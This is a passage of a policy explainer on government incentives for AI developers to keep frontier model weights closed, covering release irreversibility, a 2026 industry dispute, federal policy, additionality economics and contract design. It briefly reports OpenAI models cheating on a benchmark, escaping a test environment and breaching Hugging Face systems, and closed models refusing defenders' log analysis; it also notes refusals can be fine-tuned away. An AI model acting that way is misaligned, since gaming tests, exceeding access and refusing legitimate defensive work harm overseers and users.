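# Domestic incentives for AI firms to keep frontier model weights closed

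## What the government would be buying, and why it might want to

Domestic incentives for closed weights are benefits that a government offers to AI companies in its own jurisdiction in return for a promise not to publish the weights of their most capable models. The benefit could be a contract, protection from lawsuits, computing power, help with security or lighter regulation. A company may decline the offer and publish anyway. Governments make similar deals in other fields, as when they pay farmers to leave land unplanted. The idea appeals in AI because nobody can take back a model once it is published. But it conflicts with the declared policy of the United States, which has favored publication since 2025, so an official who wanted to offer such a benefit would need to know exactly what the government would get in return.

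### Weights, and two ways of releasing a model

A large AI model consists of a fairly short computer program and a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the program and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the output. Training accounts for nearly all the expense. The weights are cheap to store because they fit in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it.

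A model is open-weight if the developer lets anyone download those files. ("Open source" is a stricter label that, by many definitions, also requires the training code and information about the data, but people in the policy debate often use the two terms as synonyms.) The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses. Everyone else can use the model only as a service, by sending requests over the internet to the host's machines, which run the model and return an answer. Some firms publish the weights of smaller models and keep their strongest ones closed.

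A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The government would buy a non-release promise, in which a firm agrees not to publish the weights of specified models for a specified time. The promise would restrict nothing else, so the firm could still build the models, advertise them and sell access to them.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Once a model's weights are public, people copy them to their own machines and to other hosting sites, and the developer cannot find and delete every copy. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights that Microsoft hosts on its website, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

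Releasing the weights also makes the developer's safeguards easier to remove. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a network or making a pathogen. Anyone who downloads the weights can weaken or remove those refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Hedlin (2026) argues for American open models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but grants that users can often remove the guardrails easily and that a downloaded model has no "kill switch." The developer of a closed model can run filters outside the model, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close an account, and replace a faulty version for every user at once.

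A government would have less reason to pay for closure if methods for making open weights safer came to work on frontier models. In a statement that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising way to do this. Hedlin wants the United States to develop guardrails that users cannot easily remove.

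The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that reviewed the question in 2024, said in its *Recommendations* that restrictions work best before a capability first appears in an open-weight model, because removing it completely from open models afterward may be impossible. NTIA called the time between a capability's arrival in the leading closed models and its arrival in open ones the "policymaking runway."

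A government that pays for a non-release promise is buying time. A firm that keeps its weights closed this year can still publish them next year, but it can't undo publication. A government that does not yet know how dangerous a model is has some reason to pay for a delay, even if it suspects the model will turn out to be harmless. The value of the delay depends on how soon other developers publish comparable models. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months, a twelve-month promise keeps that level of capability from being openly available for only about five months.

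The payment preserves the developer's ability to monitor, correct and withdraw the model, but it does not secure everything an official might hope for. People can misuse a closed model through the service, and thieves can steal its weights. Rivals can copy part of its ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A closed model can also do damage without an outsider's help. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

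### The dispute of summer 2026

These points reached the front pages after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. US officials accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denied, and reports spread that Washington might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

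On July 24, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, circulated the open letter. The launch-day version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), carries 25 names, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Hugging Face, Mistral, Reflection, Perplexity, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not on it. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX are on the later list. Anthropic had still not signed by August 3, when the total had passed 270 companies and organizations, according to Microsoft.

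The signatories argue first that open models widen access, because startups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect this to increase competition among model developers and among sellers of cloud services, chips and applications. They also say customers gain control, because a business that holds the weights can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid depending on a single supplier. On safety, they contend that outside researchers can examine open models and find their flaws, that defenders against cyberattack need models as good as the attackers', and that a handful of closed models would each be a single point of failure. They ask policymakers for more computing access for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

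Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good." He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little except shield firms like his own from competition, since the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses. His main worry was that an authoritarian state might build the most powerful models, whether or not it published them. His second was misuse in cyber or biological attacks, along with misaligned models. He held that open weights may carry more risk in these cases because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable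 models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt.

He accepted the letter's points about access and customers' control and, for at least some uses, its point about competition. He rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years to put in place even in the best case.

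Neither the letter nor Amodei offered measurements on that last question. Amodei called the opposite outcome "at least as likely" and wanted testing to decide. The Hugging Face breach gives the signatories one real case. Axios reported that when the company tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, and its staff turned to open models they could run themselves. Refusals by closed services evidently can hurt defenders. But those open models were already public, so the case does not establish that defenders need the newest frontier model's weights. A closed developer could also meet much of the same need by giving vetted defenders special access.

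OpenAI's position is more complicated than its signature on the letter suggests. Days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which has published an open model of its own, told the outlet that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access," but within a national framework. The company had not explained how that framework would work. The spokesperson also said that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness." On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met reporters. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), he made clear that he did not support a ban, though he never quite said so. OpenAI is thus on record as opposing early restrictions and supporting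 federal evaluation of new models. The letter does not commit OpenAI or any other signatory to publishing a model.

These positions match each side's commercial interests fairly well. Closed developers earn money by selling access to models that only they hold, and Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. An official weighing a bargain should give less weight to the rhetoric on both sides, though an interested party can still be right. The dispute is also narrower than it sounded, because both sides value open models that lack dangerous capabilities. They disagree about the most capable models, which are the only ones a sensible non-release promise would cover. Neither side proposed that the government pay anybody to keep weights closed.

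### Federal policy from 2024 to late 2026

In its 2024 report, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be. It recommended a repeating cycle: collect evidence about what open models can do and how far they trail closed ones, compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crosses a threshold. The test was marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do. Possible actions ranged up to a complete ban on distribution. A milder option would let the public use a model only on a host's servers. OpenAI had similarly told the agency that there was not yet sufficient evidence about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that it could neither rule them out nor be certain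 that they were imminent.

The Trump administration moved from neutrality to encouraging open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" but commits the federal government to "a supportive environment for open models." The stated reasons resemble those in the letter a year later: startups can avoid depending on a closed supplier, businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics can run rigorous experiments. The plan also gives a geopolitical reason: open models could become global standards, and America should want those standards to be its own. The measures that followed included better access to computing power for startups and academics and an effort to spread open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

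By late 2026 the administration still backed open models at home while threatening some of the foreign firms that make them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, 2026), and he raised the prospect of sanctions for covert distillation by Chinese companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models before release left out open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told industry in August that they were considering extending it to them.

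Federal funding and contracts also supported open-weight models, as the Action Plan had. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that in May the Department of Energy took on Reflection AI, a startup that aims to build the leading American open-weight models, as a model provider for the national laboratories. On August 7 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that open weights are useful because a laboratory may need to run a model inside its own systems, keep one version of it for years and adapt it to a specialized field.

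The debate over restricting open-weight models continues. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on these models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What makes a benefit an inducement

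An inducement is a benefit that the state offers a firm in return for doing something it is free not to do. To distinguish it from the alternatives, let P be what a firm expects to gain from publishing a model's weights, including money, reputation and the goodwill of outside developers, and let K be what it expects to gain from keeping them closed. Without state intervention, the firm publishes when P is greater than K.

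| Instrument | The firm publishes when | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | P > K | nobody |
| Ban | never, if it obeys | the firm |
| Tax T on publication | P − T > K | the firm |
| Unconditional subsidy S | P + S > K + S | the state |
| Inducement B for staying closed | P > K + B | the state |

An unconditional subsidy gives a firm no new reason to keep its weights closed, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison between K and P. A tax on publishing and an equal payment for keeping weights closed change the same decisions, but they have very different effects on firms that would have kept their weights closed anyway. If K already exceeded P, a firm would pay no tax but could collect the full payment for doing what it had already planned. The share of paid-for restraint that would not have happened without the payment is called additionality, and it matters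 a great deal in choosing whom to pay.

A ban covers firms that would refuse any inducement, which matters because a single refusal can be enough to make a capability available to everyone. But a ban needs legal authority and, in the NTIA's view, significant evidence of risk, and it restricts everyone it covers even if the danger turns out not to be real. A government can offer an inducement to a few firms, for a limited time and on weaker evidence, and let it lapse if testing finds no danger. The difference shrinks when the state controls something a firm cannot do without, because an offer the firm has to accept works much like an order.

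Five kinds of inducement are open to a government in the position of the United States:

- preference in procurement, so that a firm which keeps its frontier weights closed has a better chance of winning public contracts;
- safe harbors in liability and antitrust law, that is, rules that shield a firm from a legal claim or penalty if it meets stated conditions;
- access to public computing power, land and electricity;
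- security assistance, such as help in protecting the weights from theft;
- regulatory relief, in the form of faster or lighter review.

No program offering any of these expressly for keeping weights closed appears in the NTIA's recommendations, the Action Plan's passage on open models, or the official announcements and press reports on the dispute named above, the latest of which is from December 2, 2026. One may still exist, because a single federal contract could include such a term without any announcement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) also noted that, in mid-October, the administration had still not published its review framework.

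The most similar proposals would pay firms to release weights. Hedlin would have the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight frontier models meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery, and would have some agencies prefer open models when they buy. An incentive for closure could use almost the same design, with the government publishing a condition and paying firms that meet it. But if both policies covered the same models, one department would be paying a firm to publish weights that another was paying it to withhold. The simplest way to prevent that is to limit the non-release promise to models above a stated level of dangerous capability and leave the rest to programs like Genesis.

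## Deciding which firms to pay, and how much

If a non-release promise covers only the most dangerous models, just a handful of American developers could sell one. Some of them charge for access to their best models and already keep the weights private, so paying them might change nothing. Others make money from products that open models help to sell, and would lose income by keeping the weights closed. Before setting a price, an official has to judge what each firm would do without payment.

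### What the developers do now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep their strongest models closed, so a promise limited to frontier models would commit them only to what they already do. They earn money by selling access to these models, and they also have safety reasons for keeping them closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favor of open frontier models, grants that restricting access measurably lowers several kinds of risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google do release weaker models openly. According to the same commentary, OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because it trailed the closed frontier, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes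 Google as offering less capable open models alongside stronger closed ones.

Meta has changed course twice. It published its Llama models from 2023 onward. In July 2025, however, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited risks from superintelligence and said the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta also had a commercial motive. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the company hired a new research team and gave priority to models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

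In August 2026, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that spreading access widely guards against a dangerous concentration of power. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes his promise to "resume releasing some open source models soon." The same day, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, under a license that ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes as "permissive." In September, Meta released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a much larger model's weights under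 a license with limited commercial terms. Meta said the model had met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. It may therefore hold back a model that fails them, but Meta wrote the thresholds and can change them.

Nvidia, Reflection and Amazon have business reasons to publish model weights. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explains that open models help Nvidia sell chips because businesses and regional clouds can run them on their own machines and, unlike the largest cloud companies, have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's.

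Reflection, the startup that supplies models to the Department of Energy's laboratories, makes openness its main selling point. Its chief executive told the press that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). Its likely customers are Western companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*. It already has deals with several federal agencies, according to Forlini (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. Reflection published Beam's weights on October 16. It promised businesses a lower cost per finished task, Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*.

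Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1. Amazon (2026) says customers want control over their AI, and Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that they particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. The release also helps Amazon's other businesses. Amazon reportedly optimized the model for its own chips (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). It also sells Ergo through its cloud, where a preview version on its newest chips runs about five times as fast as the standard one (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026).

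A firm that regularly publishes models would not necessarily publish a frontier model. Amazon compared Ergo with its rivals on a range of tests, two of which appear below. Most of the scores come from Amazon's own runs.

| Model | Weights | Coding (DeepSWE) | Science tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 |
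| Amazon's Ergo | open | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | open | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Reflection's Beam | open | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | 3.7 | 0.2 |

Of the four American open models, Ergo matches the closed models on this coding test but trails far behind on the science tasks, and the other three trail on both. Because none of the four is at the frontier on both, an official has to predict who would publish frontier weights during the term of the promise, rather than look up who does so now. Ergo's science score is more than double those of the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sold a generation earlier, which scored 6.3 and 9.0. If that pace holds, the firms that publish today could pass the current frontier well within two years.

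### When a firm accepts

A firm that takes the offer gets K + B, its gain from staying closed plus what the inducement is worth to it. One that refuses and publishes gets P. A firm therefore accepts if

B ≥ P − K.

B need not equal what the benefit costs the government. A firm with more computing power than it can use would place little value on getting more, however much the government had paid for it. If P − K is negative, the firm will accept any offer that has no costly conditions.

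Qiu and colleagues' model helps to explain what determines P − K. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm adapts it to a particular field. They bargain over how to share the revenue, and then the developer chooses how open to make its system. The developer's payoffs at the two extremes are

- fully open: P = εa₁ − a₀
- fully closed: K = δa₁ − ca₁

Here a₀ is the performance of the original system and a₁ its performance after adaptation. The developer's share of the revenue is δ. Running the system costs it c per unit of performance, and the reputation it gains from openness is worth ε per unit. The a₀ in the first line is the cost of documenting the system and releasing it safely, which Qiu and colleagues assume grows with its performance. Taking a₁ as given and subtracting the second line from the first gives

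P − K = (ε + c − δ)a₁ − a₀.

A developer that publishes its system gains reputation and no longer pays to run it for users, but it gives up its share of the revenue and bears the cost of release. A weak system may need a specialist's improvements before anyone will pay for it, which gives the developer a reason to open it at least partly. A strong system earns subscription and license fees without those improvements. In the model, developers generally come to prefer keeping the original system fully closed as it improves. Qiu and colleagues find a similar pattern in real releases, where the best closed AI models of each generation outperform the best open ones.

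They built the model to study rules that favor openness, such as the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork. They represent such a rule as a penalty p on any developer whose openness falls below a threshold θ, and find that the developer still closes its system completely if

p < θ(δ + a₀/a₁ − ε − c)a₁.

A penalty below that level costs the developer money and changes nothing. An unneeded inducement wastes the state's money in much the same way.

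The model has only one developer, so it cannot show how a rival's release would change the choice. Its main reward for openness is reputation, so Nvidia's chip sales and Amazon's cloud revenue would have to be added to P. The 2025 AI Frontiers commentary suggested that only firms with lucrative side businesses might share frontier models without a direct return, "and even then perhaps only for a time." An official could reasonably use the model and the commentary to make a first guess that additionality is lowest among firms that depend on selling access to their models and highest among those that publish models to sell something else.

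### Why firms will overstate their price

The government can't look up P − K in a firm's accounts, because P and K are forecasts of two different futures, only one of which will happen. They depend on what rivals publish and on what customers will pay for. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper from the think tank the Center for a New American Security, describes significant uncertainty about how demand will divide between open and closed models. Even the firm knows P − K only roughly, but it knows more than the government does because it has its own sales plans and has talked to its customers.

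It also has a strong reason to exaggerate. A firm can ask for more money if it seems to be giving up more, and it can easily claim almost anything. Nobody can check the claim afterward, because a firm that accepts the money keeps its weights closed, and nobody learns what it would have done otherwise. A firm that never meant to publish could draft a launch plan or tell reporters that it was still deciding. Meta's silence about Muse Spark 1.3 shows how little outsiders can learn from what a firm says about its plans, since an undecided firm and one holding out for money would respond in the same way.

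Board papers and budgets written before anyone mentioned a payment are better evidence, because they may show whether a firm expected to earn money from an open release. An official should insist on seeing them before negotiating a price.

### Three invented firms

Suppose the government wants three hypothetical developers to promise to keep their model weights closed for two years. Over that period, firm A would earn $600 million more by releasing its weights than by keeping them closed, and firm B would earn $300 million more. Firm C would earn $200 million less. A and B will therefore release their weights unless someone pays them not to, while C will keep its weights closed whether or not it is paid.

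If the government knew these figures, it could pay firm A $600 million, B $300 million and C nothing, for a total of $900 million. Because it doesn't know them, it might make every firm the same offer.

| Offer to each firm | Who accepts | Total paid | Additional promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | C | $100 million | 0 of 1 |
| $300 million | B and C | $600 million | 1 of 2 |
| $600 million | A, B and C | $1.8 billion | 2 of 3 |

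The lowest offer wastes the largest share of its money, because the only firm that accepts it, C, needed no payment. At $300 million per firm, B also keeps its weights closed, but A does not. If A's model is as capable as B's, the public can still download that capability, and the government has spent $600 million for very little. At $600 million per firm, all three stay closed, but half of the $1.8 billion total changes no firm's decision, because C would have stayed closed without payment and B would have done so for $300 million less.

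C's promise may still be worth something. A firm's plans can change within two years, as Meta's did, and a binding promise protects against that. But the government should pay C much less than A's full price, because it is buying protection only against the chance that C changes its mind.

### What a trial in Uganda measured

Governments and aid organizations have faced the same problem with forests. VoxDev, a site where economists summarize their research, describes payments for ecosystem services as conditional on voluntary behavior that helps the environment. Landowners who never intended to cut down trees can also collect these payments.

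*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) tested such a program in a randomized trial covering 121 villages. The sample was 1,099 landowners in western Uganda, according to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services*. In 60 of the villages, households that owned forest could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings per hectare each year for two years if they conserved it. The other 61 villages had no program. The researchers measured tree cover from high-resolution satellite images.

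Tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in the villages with payments and by 9.1 percent in those without. Jayachandran and colleagues looked for signs that people had moved their cutting to nearby land, and found none.

The villages in the program were chosen at random, so the villages without it show roughly what would have happened in the others without payment. The payments prevented a little over half of the expected loss, but most of the trees would have survived anyway. Of every 100 hectares of forest at the start, 95.8 remained after two years, and 90.9 would have remained without payment. If the program had paid for every hectare of forest in its villages, only 4.9 of the 95.8 surviving hectares, or about 5 percent, would have survived because of the payments. If only some owners joined, the program paid for fewer hectares to get the same saving, so the share was higher.

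Despite the program's low additionality, a summary of the working paper concludes that the payments slowed deforestation "at relatively low cost." The researchers reached this result by comparing the value of the delay in carbon emissions with the program's cost. A buyer can afford to pay many people who would have behaved well anyway, as long as each payment is small compared with the damage the program prevents. But a uniform offer to A, B and C has to reach $600 million before it changes A's decision, so each unnecessary payment would also be $600 million.

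The comparison also fails because people fell forests gradually, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. A program that prevents half of the felling leaves half of the threatened trees standing. If A keeps its weights closed for 23 months and publishes them in the last one, it has complied for 96 percent of the term, but anyone can have the weights from then on. The government gets only the benefit of the delay, so the program's success depends on the date of the first release rather than on average compliance.

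Officials also could not repeat the experiment with AI firms, because there are too few firms to divide into two groups and one firm's release would change what the others stood to gain from publishing. Officials will have to estimate additionality from firms' plans and incentives, and they may never learn whether their estimates were right.

### Ways to waste less

The most direct approach is targeting, or making the offer only to firms that seem likely to publish. If the government leaves out C and offers A and B $600 million each, it spends $1.2 billion and saves $600 million. Choosing the firms is difficult. Past behavior is easy to check but can mislead. Ergo was the first open-weight model that Amazon had developed itself, so an official who sorted firms by their record in November 2026 would have put Amazon with the closed developers.

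Choosing firms by their record of open releases also rewards the wrong conduct. Once C learns that only firms that have published models get paid, it can release a modest open model to qualify. The government can prevent this by counting only releases from before it announced the program, but it would then miss a late starter like Amazon. A firm's sources of income are a better guide because they are harder to fake; C cannot easily become a chipmaker to get a subsidy.

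In an auction, each firm would name the lowest payment it would accept, and the government would take the lowest offers. This suits a buyer who needs only some of what is on sale, such as a program with money for half of the forest in a district, but it is a poor way to buy promises to keep weights closed. Suppose the government wants two promises and pays both winners the amount of the lowest losing bid, a common way to encourage honest bidding. If C bids close to zero, B bids $300 million and A bids $600 million, B and C win and receive $600 million each, and A publishes its weights. The firms that give up least by staying closed bid lowest, so the auction tends to pick the firms most likely to have stayed closed without payment. If the government decides that it needs all three promises, the firms don't have to compete and each can hold out for more.

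A menu lets firms sort themselves by choosing among several offers. The usual menu pays more for a longer or broader promise, but that would fail here because C gives up nothing by staying closed, so it would make the longest promise and collect the largest payment. The larger offer has to include a condition that hurts C more than it hurts A and B.

A limit on what the firm may charge for access to the closed model could do that. C's income comes from those charges, while A and B planned to give their weights away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit would cost C $700 million over the two years and cost A and B $50 million each. The government offers each firm either $650 million for a promise with the price limit, or public recognition and no money for a promise without it. After the cost of the limit, A would have $600 million left, just enough for it to accept, and B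 accepts too. C would lose $50 million on the paid offer, so it takes the recognition. All three firms make the promise, and the government pays $1.3 billion instead of $1.8 billion. Customers can no longer download A's and B's models, but they get cheaper access to them.

That design still overpays B, and it works only if A and B earn little from access. Amazon publishes Ergo's weights and also sells the model through its cloud, so a price limit might cost it a lot. An official would have to estimate each firm's cost from information that the firms would again have reason to distort.

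Negotiating with each firm separately is probably the most practical approach, because there are so few possible sellers. The official can start with the firms that earn money from something other than access, check their claims against older documents, and offer the closed developers recognition or very little money. The government also needs a secret price ceiling for each deal, equal to what the delay is worth to the public, and should turn down any firm that asks for more. A firm that doesn't know the ceiling risks losing the deal if it exaggerates.

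## Writing the promise and making both sides keep it

Suppose firm A, the invented developer that would earn $600 million more over two years by publishing its weights, agrees to keep them closed for that sum. Lawyers for both sides have to define what A may not do. A definition that is too narrow would let A collect the money and publish something just as dangerous, while one that is too broad would have the government paying A to withhold harmless models. A also needs some assurance that the government will still pay after A has given up its launch.

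### Which models the promise covers

The simplest promise lists the models it covers by name. Nobody can dispute what is on the list, but it would leave out most of the models that A will train over the next two years, because they don't exist yet. A could also get around the promise by slightly altering a listed model and giving it a new name.

A compute threshold would also cover future models, because the promise would apply to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before starting it, so both sides can tell early whether the promise will apply. But a fixed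 threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on a broad index of AI ability, 18 points above its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits improvements at every step of training, including a more efficient first phase. Distillation also weakens a compute threshold, since it can give a small model much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

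A capability test measures the danger more directly. Testers check whether a model can, for example, exploit unknown software flaws or guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the promise applies if the model reaches a set score. But the score depends on how hard the testers try, and A wants it to be low. A could submit a model trained to refuse such tasks, even though anyone who downloaded it could remove the refusals. The testers therefore need a version without refusals, and they should not work for A. Testing also can't finish until the model exists, which makes it hard for A to plan a launch.

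A workable clause would keep every model above the threshold, and every model derived from one, closed until testers cleared it. The threshold would only determine which models need testing, so the government could set it low and reduce it as training became more efficient.

Small changes in wording can greatly change which models a promise covers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how the White House changed the scope of the pledges it obtained from AI companies in 2023. The July pledges applied to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The September pledges applied to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Under the July wording, a company could publish a model as powerful as the best closed model, as long as it was not more powerful. Under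 the September wording, a company far behind the frontier would have to withhold a harmless model because it was that company's best.

### Altered, smaller and older versions

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the promise has to apply to fine-tuned versions too. It should also apply to compressed versions, which store the same numbers less precisely, and to snapshots A saved before training ended. A should also not publish the differences between a closed model's weights and those of a public model with the same structure, since anyone could add those differences to the public weights and recover the closed model.

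Smaller models distilled from a closed model are a harder case. Many will be too weak to do harm, and researchers want them. *Position* (2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should have to publish a small "analog" of it, so that outsiders can study it and use what they learn to make the large model safer. The capability test can decide which distilled models the promise rules out. Ruling out all of them would deprive the public of that research for little gain in safety, while allowing all of them would let A publish a small model with most of the dangerous skill.

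Exemptions should depend on whether equally capable models are already public. Age alone should not exempt a model, because an old model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous.

The lawyers also have to decide when the two years begin. If the two years begin at signing, a model that A finishes in month 23 has to stay closed for only one month. If each model gets its own two years, that model has to stay closed until almost four years after signing, and A will want more than $600 million. A compromise would keep each model closed for at least a year after customers first use it, even if that year runs past the end of the contract. That would still raise the price, but by less.

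### Sharing weights without publishing them

A may have good reasons to let some outsiders use the weights directly. For instance, a hospital group or an intelligence agency may want the model on its own servers because it won't send its data to A's machines. The promise can allow this on the condition that the customer encrypts the weights, limits and logs staff access to them, passes them to nobody else and deletes them when the license ends. A should be liable for a customer's breach, or it will have little reason to choose customers carefully.

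Researchers are another group with a claim to access. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, suggests that developers might one day open some weights only to verified users. Vetting lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted the files where anyone could download them. Researchers can do much of the same work on A's machines, where they can inspect and alter the weights but can't take them away.

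CFG and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) both propose tiers of release instead of a single choice between open and closed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how a developer could move through such tiers. The company favors open weights but argues that a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, then use what it learns to choose the next step.

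| Who gets access | Purpose | Do the weights leave the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders, who use the model as a service | Find and patch flaws before attackers have the model | No |
| Vetted defenders, who fine-tune it | Build tools that detect and block attacks | No |
| Vetted safety researchers, who inspect its internals | Learn how its safeguards fail | Not necessarily |
| The public, under monitoring | Reveal how people misuse it | No |
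| Anyone, by download | Let people own, run and alter it | Yes, permanently |

A promise not to release weights can still allow every step short of release. Of these, hosted fine-tuning may be the most valuable to a government, because it gives customers much of what they want from open weights. Customers train the model on their own data, while the host keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. If A could sell this service to customers who would otherwise want to download the weights, it would give up less by staying closed and might accept less than $600 million. Thinking Machines acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning permits worse misuse than an ordinary service does, but judges the risk to be lower than with open weights. It also sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step.

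Officials could not copy the plan into a contract unchanged, because Thinking Machines does not specify what evidence should justify each step, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt the process or how to measure whether society's defenses are ready. The company also makes the final decision about its own models. It first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker and said it planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. One week gives defenders little time to learn anything. The short wait is easier to justify for this model than for a frontier model, because the Chinese open model Kimi K3 already scored higher on several of the company's own comparison tests. For a model under a non-release promise, an independent tester should approve each step, and A should set no publication date until the results are in.

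### When a comparable model appears elsewhere

A will want a release clause, which frees it from the promise once somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The government should want one too, because after that it would be paying for very little. Suppose the government pays A in eight quarterly installments of $75 million, and after six months a foreign firm publishes a model that is just as dangerous. With a release clause, the government stops paying after $150 million and A may publish its own model.

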